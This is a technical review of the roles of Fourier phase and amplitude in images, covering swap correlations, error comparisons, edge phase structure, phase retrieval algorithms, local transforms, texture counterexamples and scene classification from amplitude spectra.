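The correlation between a hybrid and each of its two sources shows how much a swap changes. Call the transform of the first picture $F$ and that of the second $G$, and leave out the zero-frequency terms. The hybrid has the phases of $F$ and the amplitudes of $G$. By Parseval's theorem, multiplying the hybrid by the first picture pixel by pixel gives the same total, up to a constant, as multiplying their matching Fourier coefficients (with one of each pair conjugated). The phases are equal, so they cancel, and the correlation is

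$$\rho=\frac{\sum|F||G|}{\sqrt{\sum|F|^2\,\sum|G|^2}}$$

No term in the numerator is negative, so the hybrid can't be negatively correlated with the picture that supplied its phases, whatever the other picture shows. If the two amplitude spectra are proportional, the correlation is 1 and the swap changes only the contrast.

Real spectra are never exactly proportional. Suppose that both pictures have the same average power $P$ at each frequency, and that their amplitudes vary independently around that average as the sum of many unrelated waves would. Such amplitudes follow the Rayleigh distribution, whose mean is $\sqrt{\pi P}/2$. The product $|F||G|$ then averages $\pi P/4$, while $|F|^2$ and $|G|^2$ each average $P$. The power cancels, which leaves

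$$\rho\approx\frac{\pi}{4}\approx 0.785$$

(Kermisch's 78 percent is the same $\pi/4$, because it also comes from Rayleigh amplitudes.)

The hybrid's correlation with the picture that supplied the amplitudes is a weighted average of the cosines of the phase differences between the two pictures. If the phases are unrelated, positive and negative cosines cancel, so the expected correlation is zero. For pictures with 1/f spectra, the actual correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.1. But two landscapes with a bright sky above dark ground have partly related phases, so a hybrid of them would resemble both.

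Since $P$ cancels, this result requires the images to share a spectrum, but that spectrum doesn't have to be 1/f. Mammograms are a useful check because their spectra differ from those of natural scenes. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes an earlier experiment that made hybrids by swapping the amplitude spectra of mammograms of fatty and dense breast tissue. Looking at one kind of image for a while changes how the next one appears, and this after-effect followed the phase of the hybrid. The researchers expected this because the two kinds of mammogram have similar amplitude spectra.

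The same method gives the expected correlation for other changes. For a phase-only image with constant amplitudes, $\rho$ is the mean amplitude of the original divided by its root-mean-square amplitude. For a smooth 1/f spectrum from 1 to 128 cycles per picture, that ratio is 0.64. Rayleigh variation multiplies it by $\sqrt{\pi/4}$, or 0.89, to give about 0.56. For phase noise spread evenly between $-\theta$ and $+\theta$, the formula for quantised phases again gives the correlation, $\sin\theta/\theta$, with $\theta$ in radians.

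| Change to the original | Expected correlation with it |
|---|---|
| Amplitudes from the average spectrum of similar pictures | 0.89 |
| Amplitudes from another picture with the same average spectrum | 0.79 |
| Amplitudes from another picture, with slopes of 1.01 and 1.55 | 0.64 |
| Constant amplitudes (whitening) | 0.56 |
| Phase noise of up to 90° either way | 0.64 |
| Phase noise of up to 120° either way | 0.41 |
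| Random phases | 0 |

The top row is higher than the second because an average spectrum lacks the random peaks and dips of another photograph. This fits the observation that Oppenheim and Lim's reconstruction looked more natural with average amplitudes than with constant ones. The row for phase noise of up to 120 degrees helps explain the animal-detection result of Wichmann and colleagues, since their pictures still had a correlation of 0.41 with the originals.

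Correlation is only a rough guide to recognition, however. The range from 1 to 128 cycles covers seven octaves, which hold equal energy in a 1/f picture. If a filter keeps only the two coarsest octaves, the correlation with the original is $\sqrt{2/7}$, or 0.53. That is almost as high as for the whitened picture, but viewers can recognise far more in the whitened picture, which looks like a line drawing, than in the filtered one, which is a few soft blobs.

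Chiang (2000), in *The Importance of Fourier Phases for the Morphology of Gravitational Clustering*, measured such correlations in simulated maps of how matter clusters in the universe. Phase-only and amplitude-swapped maps correlated with the originals much better than random-phase maps did, and put dense clusters in the right places, but partly lost the clusters' relative densities. The phase-only maps preserved the ranking of densities better than the swapped maps, whose amplitudes came from a simulation with a different starting spectrum.

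Chiang also ran simulations with the same starting phases but different starting spectra. After smoothing, maps matched well if their spectra had similar slopes and poorly if the slopes were very different, even at scales where gravity had not yet disturbed the phases much. So maps that share phases match closely only if their spectra are also reasonably similar.

*Statistical Interpretation of the Importance of Phase Information* (2007) gives a related proof. For random amplitudes, the inverse transform tends towards one positive value at the origin and zero everywhere else. No such result holds for random phases. Combining an image's phases with random amplitudes is equivalent to convolving its phase-only image with the inverse transform of the amplitudes. Since that transform is nearly a single point, the edges stay where they were. Its remaining values are tiny but numerous, and they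 appear in the picture as noise. For Rayleigh amplitudes, they hold about 21 percent of the transform's energy.

These calculations apply even to pictures that show nothing recognisable. If two frames of static from an untuned television swapped phases, each hybrid would have a correlation of about 0.79 with the frame that supplied its phases and close to 0 with the other. A hybrid of two photographs is likewise a noisy copy of the one that supplied its phases, and people can usually recognise what a moderately noisy photograph shows. This supports the recognition claim for ordinary photographs, but it isn't evidence that phase is a special code for meaning.

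The swap result also isn't evidence that amplitude carries no information, because amplitude can be a good clue to a picture's category even when the swapped image follows the phase. In the Gaudí comparison, natural scenes and contemporary buildings had average slopes of 1.01 and 1.55, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.18. If the slopes follow bell curves, a cutoff at about 1.25 would correctly sort about 95 percent of the photographs from their amplitudes alone. Yet an image made by a swap between the two groups would still have a correlation of about 0.64 with the picture that supplied its phases.

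### Amplitude and phase errors of the same size

Hsiao, Ip and Millane (2003), in *Effects of Spectral Amplitude and Phase Errors on Interpretability of Images*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They measured the squared difference between a damaged image and the original, divided by the sum of squares of the original. If the errors are independent and average zero, this relative error is

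$$\langle e^2\rangle=2\langle 1-\cos\Delta\varphi\rangle+\sigma_a^2$$

Here $\Delta\varphi$ is the phase error, $\sigma_a^2$ is the mean squared amplitude error divided by the mean squared amplitude, and the angle brackets denote averages. When the errors are small, the first term is close to the mean squared phase error in radians. By this measure, a typical phase error of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) does as much damage as an amplitude error of 10 percent, so small errors in phase are no worse than small errors in amplitude.

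Large errors at first seemed to favour phase dominance. At a relative error of 1.5, the picture with only amplitude errors was quite recognisable and the one with only phase errors was not. Hsiao and colleagues attribute this largely to scaling. Large random amplitude errors add energy to a picture, and the formula counts the extra contrast as damage, although viewers mostly ignore it. They therefore scaled the damaged image to the energy of the original, which changes the formula to

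$$\langle e_s^2\rangle=2\left(1-\frac{\langle\cos\Delta\varphi\rangle}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_a^2}}\right)$$

The fraction is the correlation between the two images, so the scaled error is $2(1-\rho)$. In the first comparison, $\sigma_a$ was 1.2 for the picture with amplitude errors, giving a correlation of 0.64, while the picture with phase errors had a correlation of only 0.25. The two counted as equally damaged only under a measure that penalised one of them for its contrast.

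When Hsiao and colleagues matched the scaled errors instead, the pictures looked more alike in quality, though those with amplitude errors were still slightly more recognisable. However, a large random error can push an amplitude below zero, which shifts the phase by 180 degrees, so some of the supposed amplitude damage was phase damage. They ran the simulation again with every negative amplitude set to zero and adjusted the errors to match. At a scaled error of 1.5, all the pictures were then about equally unrecognisable.

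They conclude that amplitude and phase errors have similar effects when the resulting image error is the same. *Effects of spectral amplitude and phase errors on image reconstruction* (Hsiao and Millane, 2004) also recommends scaling by energy, because the scaled error seems to match how good the images look. Both papers rely on a formula that only approximately matches perceived quality, and the 2003 paper warns that squared error is a poor measure for features such as edges, to which vision is especially sensitive.

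This can be reconciled with the swap because, as Hsiao and colleagues point out, another photograph's amplitudes are much closer to the right ones than random amplitudes are. The correlation of 0.785 calculated above corresponds to a scaled error of 0.43, which is below the 0.5 of the mildest damage in their printed examples. Unrelated phases give an error of about 2. In a swap, phase dominates because replacing the phases is a much larger change than replacing the amplitudes. A fair comparison would have to match the size of the changes first. Hsiao and colleagues left open what happens when the amplitude errors are large but still follow the original's overall fall with frequency, which is the case closest to a swap.

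### Edges as aligned phases

So far the argument applies equally to all images, including static. But people immediately see the difference between a photograph and a phase-scrambled version of it, although the two have identical amplitudes and therefore identical autocorrelations. The photograph must have structure that averages over pairs of pixels don't capture.

Field gives the example of an image made of short line segments in random directions. If two neighbouring points have the same brightness, there is probably a third point of that brightness further along the same line. This relation involves three pixels, so it is a third-order statistic, and neither the power spectrum nor the autocorrelation contains information about it.

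The most important relations of this kind occur at edges. Wang and Simoncelli (2004) note in *Local Phase Coherence and the Perception of Blur* that all the component waves have the same phase at an isolated line or step edge. They are all at a crest at a thin bright line, and all halfway up from trough to crest at a step from dark to light.

A row of evenly spaced dark and light stripes can serve as an example. Its brightness is a sum of waves,

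$$\sin x+\tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x+\tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5x+\dots$$

The amplitudes fall as 1/f, but a wave of a given height gets steeper in proportion to f, so each wave adds exactly 1 to the slope of the sum at $x=0$. With 64 waves (the finest has 127 cycles), the slope at the edge is 64. If a program randomises the phases but keeps the amplitudes, some waves rise at any given point while others fall, so the typical slope drops to $\sqrt{64/2}$, or 5.7, and the sharp edge disappears.

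Some phases matter more than others for this. *Modelling local phase of images and textures with applications in phase denoising* (2018) reports that in a patch with an edge, the phases of strong coefficients have a clear structure, while those of weak coefficients are spread almost evenly around the circle. One therefore needs the amplitudes to tell which phases are informative.

Wang and Simoncelli's main result concerns blur. In the global transform, a Gaussian blur looks like a pure amplitude change. They analysed images with wavelets instead, which are small wave patterns, each confined to one place and one range of frequencies. Near a sharp edge at $x_0$, the wavelet phase $\Phi$ at scale $s$ and position $p$ satisfies

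$$\Phi(s,p)=\Phi\left(1,\;x_0+\frac{p-x_0}{s}\right)$$

A sharp edge looks the same at every scale, so the pattern of phases at one scale is a stretched copy of the pattern at another, centred on the edge. A program can therefore predict the phases at fine scales from those at coarser ones. Blur breaks this relation because a blurred edge looks different at different scales.

Wang and Simoncelli tested this on 1,000 sharp photographs and blurred copies of them. They predicted the phase of each coefficient at the finest scale from the two scales above it. The predictions worked well in sharp photographs, especially for strong coefficients, and worse in blurred ones. They suggest that people may notice blur in this way, but they didn't test viewers. Even if people don't, a program that changes only the amplitudes of the global transform can disturb the local phases that make an edge sharp.

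They also note that the visual system seems to allow for differences in amplitude between scenes. A photograph with few edges can have a steeply falling spectrum and still look sharp. Thomson and Foster found something similar in an experiment with nine images. Two observers saw pairs of pictures, each for 800 milliseconds, and judged whether they were identical. Pictures that differed did so only in the steepness of their power spectra. The observers found small differences hardest to detect when the spectrum was near the image's own natural slope, whether that slope was steep or shallow. When the phases were randomised, this pattern disappeared and the observers generally needed larger differences. The phases therefore affect how visible an amplitude change is, and people don't simply compare each picture with a standard 1/f spectrum.

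### Phase structure and sensitivity to noise

Thomson and colleagues looked for a single number that would capture the structure missing from phase-scrambled images. They used 85 natural scenes and made 100 random-phase versions of each, 8,500 in total. Their two candidates were skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of pixel values is, and kurtosis, which measures how far extreme values dominate. For an image with zero mean,

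$$\text{skewness}=\frac{\langle x^3\rangle}{\langle x^2\rangle^{3/2}},\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{\langle x^4\rangle}{\langle x^2\rangle^{2}}-3$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over pixels. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis of a bell-shaped distribution zero. If one pixel in a hundred is 10 or −10 and all the others are 0, the kurtosis is 97.

Both numbers also depend on the amplitude spectrum, so Thomson and colleagues whitened each image first. The resulting phase-only kurtosis is close to zero for random-phase images and always positive for natural images, which is plausible for pictures that are mostly flat with a few strong edges. They then measured how much completely randomising the phases changed each statistic. Both phase-only measures changed by several orders of magnitude more in natural scenes than in images whose phases were already random. The distributions of changes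 for the two kinds of image didn't overlap, though they did without whitening.

In the experiment that followed, two observers saw three pictures one after another, for 300 milliseconds each, and had to pick the odd one out. All three had the same power spectrum, but two had completely random phases and the other kept part of its phase structure. The observers needed about 10 to 45 percent of the phase structure, depending on which of 15 images was used. At 10 percent, the phases were randomly shifted by up to 162 degrees in either direction, and at 45 percent by up to 99 degrees.

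Observers could distinguish some pictures from noise when the correlation with the original, calculated from the $\sin\theta/\theta$ formula, was only 0.11, but others only when it reached about 0.57. Correlation can't explain this difference, because a given level of phase noise reduces it equally in every picture. Phase-only kurtosis predicted the thresholds much better. Thomson and colleagues built a model observer that uses this statistic to judge whether a partly randomised picture can be told apart from fully randomised ones. Its thresholds had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ones. They had set the model's average threshold to match each observer's, so this tested only how well the model predicted differences between images. One of the two observers was an author.

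They don't think the brain calculates kurtosis. In Fourier terms, kurtosis is a sum over combinations of four gratings, and it is positive when the phase difference within one pair tends to correlate with the phase difference within another. Later cells could detect this by comparing the outputs of cells that respond to relative phase. Such a mechanism would respond to an edge wherever it appeared, since shifting a picture changes its phases but not its kurtosis.

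The observers had to detect that a picture contained structure, which is easier than naming what it showed. A page of randomly scattered black squares would also have high phase-only kurtosis, because it has a few sharp edges on a flat background. Phase-only kurtosis separates structured pictures from noise, but many pictures of quite different things have similar values.

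## 1980 to 2009: images that follow their amplitude, and reconstruction from amplitude alone

A hybrid made from one photograph's phases and another's amplitudes resembles the first photograph, partly because most photographs have similar amplitude spectra and partly because the transform covers the whole picture at once. If either condition fails, the hybrid can resemble the second photograph instead. In the early 1980s, engineers also proved that the amplitudes of a picture, sampled finely enough, usually determine the picture almost completely.

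### What phase alone or amplitude alone determines

Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, proved that if two finite signals have the same phases at every frequency, one is usually a stronger or weaker copy of the other. They treat a signal's samples as the coefficients of a polynomial, so (6, 5, 1) becomes $6+5z+z^2$. The theorem applies if neither signal's polynomial has a root of magnitude one or a pair of reciprocal roots.

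The condition excludes symmetrical signals. For example, (1, 3, 1) and (1, 4, 1) have identical phases, because both are symmetrical about a middle sample large enough that every wave peaks there. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover the recording of a sentence, a loud click and the reversed sentence. Hayes and colleagues expect most finite signals of practical interest to meet the condition.

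The signal can be calculated directly by solving linear equations. The tangent of each phase is a ratio of two weighted sums of the samples, so every known phase gives one equation. For a signal of $N$ samples, $N-1$ phases at different frequencies are enough. The ordinary transform supplies only about half that many, so the computer first adds $N$ zeros to the signal, which makes the transform sample the spectrum twice as finely. For a picture, this means adding a black border. Hayes and colleagues recovered a 12-by-12-pixel picture this way, and the result was indistinguishable from the original. They warned that rounding errors could become severe for larger problems.

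Their theorems about amplitude cover a much narrower class of signals, which they call "very restrictive". In one dimension, different signals can have the same amplitudes at every frequency. For example, (6, 5, 1) and (3, 7, 2) both have an autocorrelation of 62, 35 and 6 at displacements of 0, 1 and 2 samples, so their amplitudes are identical. Their polynomials are $(2+z)(3+z)$ and $(1+2z)(3+z)$. Reversing the coefficients of the first factor turns one signal into the other without changing the amplitudes. Longer signals have more factors to reverse. According to *On The 2D Phase Retrieval Problem* (2016), up to $2^{N-2}$ essentially different signals of $N$ samples can share one autocorrelation, which for 20 samples is 262,144.

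Pictures mostly escape this problem because a polynomial in two variables usually has no factors. A picture of two by two pixels, with $p$ and $q$ in the top row and $r$ and $s$ in the bottom row, corresponds to

$$p+q\,z_1+r\,z_2+s\,z_1z_2$$

This splits into a factor in $z_1$ and a factor in $z_2$ only if $ps=qr$. Values drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of satisfying that equation. Hayes (1982), in *The reconstruction of a multidimensional sequence from the phase or magnitude*, showed that either the phases or the amplitudes alone are enough to recover a large class of such signals.

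*Image Reconstruction from Gabor Magnitudes* (Wundrich, von der Malsburg and Würtz, 2002) states the amplitude theorem for a picture of $N_1$ by $N_2$ pixels. For almost every such picture, the amplitudes at $(2N_1-1)(2N_2-1)$ points on a grid of frequencies leave only four candidates: the picture itself, its negative, and each of these rotated by half a turn. If the picture's position is also unknown, shifted copies are candidates too. *Phase Retrieval with Application to Optical Imaging* (2014) also credits Bruck and Sodin, and Bates, with this result.

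The fine sampling is essential because the ordinary transform of a 224 by 224 pixel picture has 25,090 independent amplitudes, too few to determine 50,176 pixel values. The finer grid has 99,905. In the four-sample example at the start of this reference, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) had the same amplitudes. Adding four zeros to the end of each signal makes their amplitudes differ. The one-cycle wave of the longer transform has an amplitude of 1 for the first signal and 0.54 for the second.

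These theorems contradict the claim that finely sampled amplitudes carry no information about a picture's content. A spectrum that identifies a picture, up to a rotation and a reversal of light and dark, must contain information about what the picture shows. The ordinary spectrum contains less information and has too few numbers to rebuild a picture, but that doesn't mean it contains no information about the content.

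### How phase retrieval works

The theorems say that a solution exists, but not how to find it. Fienup (2012), in *Phase retrieval algorithms*, describes the methods that made this practical. The computer knows the amplitudes and a few facts about the image, typically that brightness is never negative and that the object lies within a certain outline. It starts from a random guess and repeats four steps:

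1. Take the Fourier transform of the current guess.
2. Keep the resulting phases, but replace the amplitudes with the measured ones.
3. Transform back to an image.
4. Set every pixel that is negative or outside the outline to zero, and use the result as the next guess.

Step 2 makes the guess agree with the measurements, and step 4 makes it agree with the known facts about the object. Each correction slightly disturbs the agreement produced by the other, but the total error can't rise from one round to the next. As the rounds continue, the phases may approach those of the real object.

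This simple version often gets stuck. Fienup's hybrid input-output method changes step 4. Where a pixel's new value breaks the rules, the computer multiplies that value by a fraction, usually between 0.5 and 1, and subtracts the result from the pixel's value in the previous guess. This pushes the pixel towards an acceptable value over several rounds and can get a stuck search moving again.

The search is hard because two images may both fit the measured amplitudes when their average may not. For example, an image and its negative have the same amplitudes, but their average is blank. Averaging two images with the same phases does preserve those phases. When the phases are known and the amplitudes are missing, a similar back-and-forth procedure always converges under the right conditions. Hayes and colleagues tried it on a signal of eight samples, and after 1,000 rounds with a 128-point transform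 every value was correct to three decimal places.

In Fienup's first experiments, on one-dimensional signals, the reconstructions varied widely and showed only the object's general shape. The results for pictures were much better, which suggested, even before the general theorem appeared, that the solution was unique. A sceptical sponsor then arranged a blind test with simulated telescope data from a photograph of a satellite, and the method passed. In a later test with a deliberately loose outline, the hybrid method's picture was still poor after 160 rounds. It eventually converged to the satellite rotated by half a turn, which has the same amplitudes and counts as a correct answer.

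Phase retrieval has become an important method in X-ray imaging. Crystallographers can measure a crystal's amplitudes only at the spots of its diffraction pattern, which are twice as far apart as the method allows. A small object that isn't a crystal scatters X-rays in all directions, so a detector can sample its pattern as finely as necessary. Physics Today's *A phase odyssey* describes how Jianwei Miao combined this fine sampling with an iterative algorithm to make very high-resolution X-ray images of non-crystalline samples.

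Reconstruction from amplitude alone is still not guaranteed to succeed. *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017) states that no systematic method exists for calculating a picture from its amplitudes, even though they determine almost every picture uniquely. Barnett, Epstein and colleagues (2018), in *Geometry of the Phase Retrieval Problem*, observe that researchers have paid relatively little attention to whether the problem is well posed, including whether small measurement errors cause only small errors in the picture. Some phase information makes the task easier, and *Signal Reconstruction from Signed Fourier Transform Magnitude* (1983) shows that the amplitudes plus one bit of phase per frequency determine a signal under mild restrictions, even in one dimension. Shapiro and Porat (1998), in *Image representation by spectral amplitude*, proved that their algorithm works best on images of geometric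 form.

A viewer still can't read an image from its amplitude spectrum. Each squared amplitude is a sum over all pairs of pixels, so no single amplitude shows what is at a particular place. To reconstruct the image, a computer has to find one that satisfies all the amplitudes together. Alieva and Calvo (2003), in *Image Reconstruction from Amplitude-Only and Phase-Only Data in the Fractional Fourier Domain*, inverted the amplitudes of a photograph of children without attempting to retrieve the phases. The result showed no significant detail, whereas the phase-only image clearly showed the edges. The two spectra can therefore be similarly informative in theory, even though only the phase spectrum produces a recognisable picture when inverted without the other.

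### Swapping small patches

The evidence so far concerns transforms of whole images. In *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991) divided natural images into patches, transformed each patch separately, and swapped the amplitudes and phases of matching patches in different images. (This Hayes is not the one who proved the theorems.) The hybrid looked like the image that supplied the phases when the patches were large, but like the image that supplied the amplitudes when they were small enough.

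In the extreme case, each patch is a single pixel. The transform of one pixel has only one coefficient, the pixel's value. Its amplitude is the brightness, and its phase is zero because brightness isn't negative. Replacing the first picture's amplitudes with the second's therefore reproduces the second picture exactly.

A patch of two by two pixels has four coefficients: the sum of the pixels and three differences between them. All four are real numbers, so each phase is only a plus or minus sign. When one image supplies the amplitudes and another the phases, the first determines the brightness of every patch and the strength of the contrast within it, while the second determines only which side of the patch is lighter.

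The calculations for whole-image swaps give a rough estimate of the patch size at which a hybrid resembles both source pictures equally. The estimate assumes that both pictures have 1/f spectra from 1 to 128 cycles, which gives seven octaves of equal energy, and that their phases are unrelated. With 16 patches across the picture, the average brightnesses of the patches carry roughly the three coarsest octaves, which the hybrid takes from the picture that supplies the amplitudes. In the other four octaves, the hybrid has a correlation of about 0.785 with the picture that supplies the phases.

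| Patches across the picture | Correlation with the amplitude source | Correlation with the phase source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 5/7 × 0.785 = 0.56 |
| 16 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/7 × 0.785 = 0.45 |
| 32 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 3/7 × 0.785 = 0.34 |

On this estimate, the two are about equal when a picture 256 pixels wide has patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Real photographs will differ, because a patch of sky has much weaker contrast than a patch of leaves, and the amplitudes also carry that pattern of contrast into the hybrid.

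That pattern may partly explain why mean brightness doesn't fully account for the dominance of amplitude in small patches. Morgan and colleagues report that this dominance was "not simply due to the DC component", meaning the patches' average brightness. The remaining amplitudes still describe a patch's contrast and the direction of its stripes or edges. In a patch eight pixels wide, the wrong phase can displace an edge by only a few pixels, so the edge stays in roughly the right part of the picture.

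Morgan and colleagues explain the reversal in similar terms. A patchwise image records where each patch is, which they call "local sign", and the texture inside it, which depends more on amplitude than on phase. A global transform has no patches with positions known in advance, so its phases must encode where edges and other localised features are. Short and long stretches of speech differ in the same way.

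They also found that low-pass filtering the images first, which removes fine gratings, made amplitude more dominant. This would be expected if the phases within a patch mainly position its fine detail. A blurred picture has less of that detail, so the average brightness of each patch accounts for more of the image.

Alieva and Calvo found the same transition without using patches. They used the fractional Fourier transform, which changes gradually from the original image at an angle of 0 degrees to the ordinary Fourier transform at 90 degrees. At 9 degrees, the amplitudes alone and the phases alone each gave a useful picture of the children in the photograph. The phases reproduced high-contrast details better, while the amplitudes were better for low-contrast ones such as a baby's face. At 45 degrees, the amplitudes gave only the children's outlines, but the phases still gave recognisable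 faces. Phase gradually became more important as the transform's values corresponded less to particular places in the image.

### Reconstruction from local amplitudes

Wundrich and colleagues studied an intermediate case relevant to both computer vision and the brain. They analysed images with Gabor wavelets, which are small patches of grating that fade out on all sides. The response at each position is a complex number. Its magnitude measures how strongly the image near that point resembles the grating, and its phase gives the exact position of the bars. Simple cells in the visual cortex respond roughly like Gabor wavelets, and there is evidence that complex cells calculate something like the magnitudes.

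Programs for recognising faces and hand gestures use the magnitudes partly because they change little when an image shifts slightly. Wundrich and colleagues proved that the magnitudes determine almost every image, except for its average brightness and whether it is the picture or its negative. This guarantee requires sampling the magnitudes twice as densely in each dimension as the full complex responses. Because each magnitude belongs to a known place in the image, the magnitudes also rule out the rotated copies that the global transform's magnitudes can't distinguish from the original.

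Their reconstruction method resembles Fienup's. The computer begins with the phases of an image of random noise and combines them with the true magnitudes. For each set of wavelets, it removes any frequencies that don't belong, then converts the result to an image and transforms it again to get better phases. Wundrich and colleagues tried this on three images of 128 by 128 pixels, which they enlarged to 256 by 256. About ten rounds were enough for a clearly recognisable picture. After 1,300 rounds the reconstructions were very good, with slight brightness errors in smooth areas, although one was a negative.

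This success depends on having many measurements. The wavelets came in eight sizes and 16 orientations, which gave 128 magnitudes at each pixel of the enlarged image, or about 512 for each pixel of the original. The theorem also allows exceptions. Photographs make up only a tiny fraction of all possible images, so Wundrich and colleagues concede that many photographs could in principle be exceptions. They consider this highly unlikely, because a slightly altered photograph is usually still a photograph, but they have no proof.

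Local magnitudes alone can therefore retain nearly everything needed to rebuild the image, and randomly changing them may destroy its content. The recognition claim about global amplitudes doesn't apply to wavelets or other local transforms.

### Textures and other counterexamples

When two whole pictures exchange amplitude spectra, the result can also look more like the picture that supplied the amplitude. *Perceived blur in naturally contoured images depends on phase* (2010) cites several such swap studies, including one by Tadmor and Tolhurst from 1993, as evidence that both amplitude and phase determine how an image looks. Vision researchers also cite 1991 work by Juvells and colleagues as evidence that phase doesn't always matter more than amplitude.

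*Significance of phase and amplitude in the Fourier domain* (Lohmann, Mendlovic and Shabtay, 1997) showed, according to Alieva and Calvo, that whether phase or amplitude dominates depends strongly on a signal's symmetry and on whether its values are real numbers. Photographs have real values, but a light wave has complex ones because it has its own phase at every point.

If a signal is itself the Fourier transform of a photograph, transforming it again gives the photograph rotated by half a turn. The signal's Fourier amplitudes are therefore the brightnesses of the photograph, and its Fourier phases are all zero. Swapping the amplitudes of two such signals turns each into the other. This can happen even without complex numbers, because the signal is real-valued when the photograph is unchanged by a half turn.

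Millane and Hsiao replied in 2003 with *On apparent counterexamples to phase dominance*, arguing that some of the supposed exceptions are not real exceptions. Mean brightness, for example, can mislead. In a photograph with an average brightness of 128 and a standard deviation of 50, the zero-frequency term holds 87 percent of the total energy but carries no information about where things are in the image. Hsiao and colleagues subtracted the average before adding errors to their images, because phase errors in this large term would otherwise have caused large, erratic changes.

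The exceptions that involve textures are real, though, and the correlation formula for swaps predicts them. Suppose picture A consists of 8 vertical stripes and picture B of 20 horizontal ones, both with smoothly varying brightness. No frequency is strong in both pictures, so the products of their amplitudes are all zero. The correlation between A and a hybrid with A's phases and B's amplitudes is therefore zero too. The hybrid shows B's horizontal stripes, perhaps in a different position, because A has no grating at their frequency and the phase it supplies there is only rounding error.

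Woven cloth, brick walls and other regular textures are less extreme examples of the same thing. *Amplitude swapping*, a page in the documentation for the image-analysis package ImagePhaseCongruency, demonstrates the usual result with a lighthouse and a mandrill, but adds that the reverse can apply to textures whose amplitude is concentrated at a few frequencies. A hybrid with the amplitudes of a brick wall will keep the spacing and direction of the bricks, but may lose their sharp outlines, which depend on the relative phases of the wall's gratings.

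This result is consistent with Hsiao and colleagues' finding that amplitude and phase errors of the same size do similar damage, because swapping the amplitudes of two unrelated regular textures is a very large change. After such a swap, an image can follow its amplitude even if amplitude has no special connection with texture.

Clouds are a less clear-cut case because they have neither the sharp edges of buildings nor the regular spacing of bricks. In *Phase-amplitude study of clouds*, Galleani, Cohen and colleagues (2002) reconstructed images, controlling how much phase and amplitude each contributed, and concluded that both help create the cloud-like appearance.

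### Removing content without changing any phase

Even in an ordinary photograph, a change to the amplitudes alone can remove what the picture shows. A Gaussian blur multiplies a grating of $f$ cycles per pixel by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the blur in pixels. This is always positive, so no phase changes. Suppose a photograph contains a notice whose letters have strokes four pixels wide, with gaps of the same width between them. The main grating in the lettering then repeats every eight pixels. A blur with $\sigma=8$ multiplies it by about three billionths. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so the grating vanishes when the computer rounds the pixel values, and the notice becomes a blank patch.

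In exact arithmetic, the notice would still be recoverable. Hayes and colleagues suggested using their phase theorem to sharpen pictures after an unknown symmetrical blur. Such a blur leaves the tangent of every phase unchanged, as long as it doesn't reduce any amplitude to zero, and the tangents determine the original picture up to a constant factor. They didn't establish how sensitive the method would be to errors in the phases, which any real picture has. The gratings in the notice are so weak that their measured phases would consist only of errors.

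Changes that leave the phases alone can also look very different to viewers. *Perceived blur in naturally contoured images depends on phase* used artificial patterns of sharp, curved contours with a nearly natural amplitude spectrum, and blurred them in three ways: by making the amplitude spectrum steeper, with a Gaussian filter, and with a filter that reverses some phases, as an out-of-focus eye does. Observers could match the Gaussian blur with the phase-reversing one, but they couldn't match either by changing the spectrum's steepness, even though that change and the Gaussian blur both leave every phase intact.

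A zero-phase filter can also remove an object. For example, a photograph taken through a window might include the reflection of a blind with 16 evenly spaced slats, whose light adds to the light from the scene. If the slats are horizontal and fill a frame of 256 by 256 pixels, the blind contributes only to the average brightness and to gratings with 16, 32, 48 and so on up to 128 cycles down the picture. A filter that multiplies those eight gratings by zero and all the others by one deletes the slats. The scene also loses those eight gratings, out of more than 32,000, and the rest keep their original phase.

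The blind is easy to filter out because it is so regular. A cat in the same photograph would contribute to nearly all the gratings, as would the sofa under it, so no zero-phase filter could remove the cat and leave the sofa intact. Such filters select by size and direction, so they are most likely to destroy small print, distant faces, fine fabrics and fences. A large shape will often survive a filter that removes everything written on it.

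## 2001 to 2011: whether people use amplitude to recognise scenes, animals and faces

Different kinds of scene typically have different amplitude spectra. For example, photographs of coasts tend to have long horizontal edges, while photographs of tall buildings tend to have long vertical ones. A computer can use these differences to sort photographs into categories with high accuracy, so the claim that amplitude carries no information is false. For most of the 2000s, vision scientists disagreed about whether people use these differences too.

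### How a computer sorts photographs by amplitude

In *Modeling the shape of the scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) set out to recognise a scene without first finding the objects in it. Their model estimates a photograph's naturalness, openness, roughness, expansion and ruggedness from its spectrum and from coarse information about location.

To sort pictures by amplitude alone, the computer transforms each one, discards the phases and adds up the power in a number of bins, each covering a range of directions and frequencies. Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019), in *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization*, for example, used four directions and 20 frequencies, which gave 80 numbers per picture. The simplest way to turn such numbers into a decision is a weighted sum,

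$$s=w_1p_1+w_2p_2+\dots+w_np_n$$

where $p_k$ is the power in bin $k$. The computer chooses the weights from photographs that people have already labelled, so that $s$ tends to be high for one category and low for the other. It then applies the same weights to new photographs. With only two bins, one for horizontal bars and one for vertical bars, weights of 1 and −1 would give a positive score to a typical coast and a negative one to a typical tower. The score hardly depends on how high the horizon is, because shifting a picture barely changes its amplitudes.

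*Localized information is necessary for scene categorization, including the Natural/Man-made distinction* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) reports that Oliva and Torralba's model used amplitude alone to sort photographs into coasts, forests, mountains, open country, city centres, highways, streets and tall buildings with 86 percent accuracy. Guessing would give 12.5 percent, and adding information about location raised the model's accuracy only to 92 percent. Choosing among eight equally common categories takes three bits of information. If the model's mistakes were spread evenly across the seven wrong categories, 86 percent accuracy amounts to about 2.0 bits and 92 percent to about 2.4.

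In 2003 Torralba and Oliva extended the idea by compressing each spectrum into principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between pictures. Wichmann and colleagues report that three components were enough to separate natural from man-made scenes with 80 percent accuracy, and that more complex methods reached 94 percent. Torralba and Oliva also suggested that this kind of statistic could predict whether a scene contained a particular object, such as an animal.

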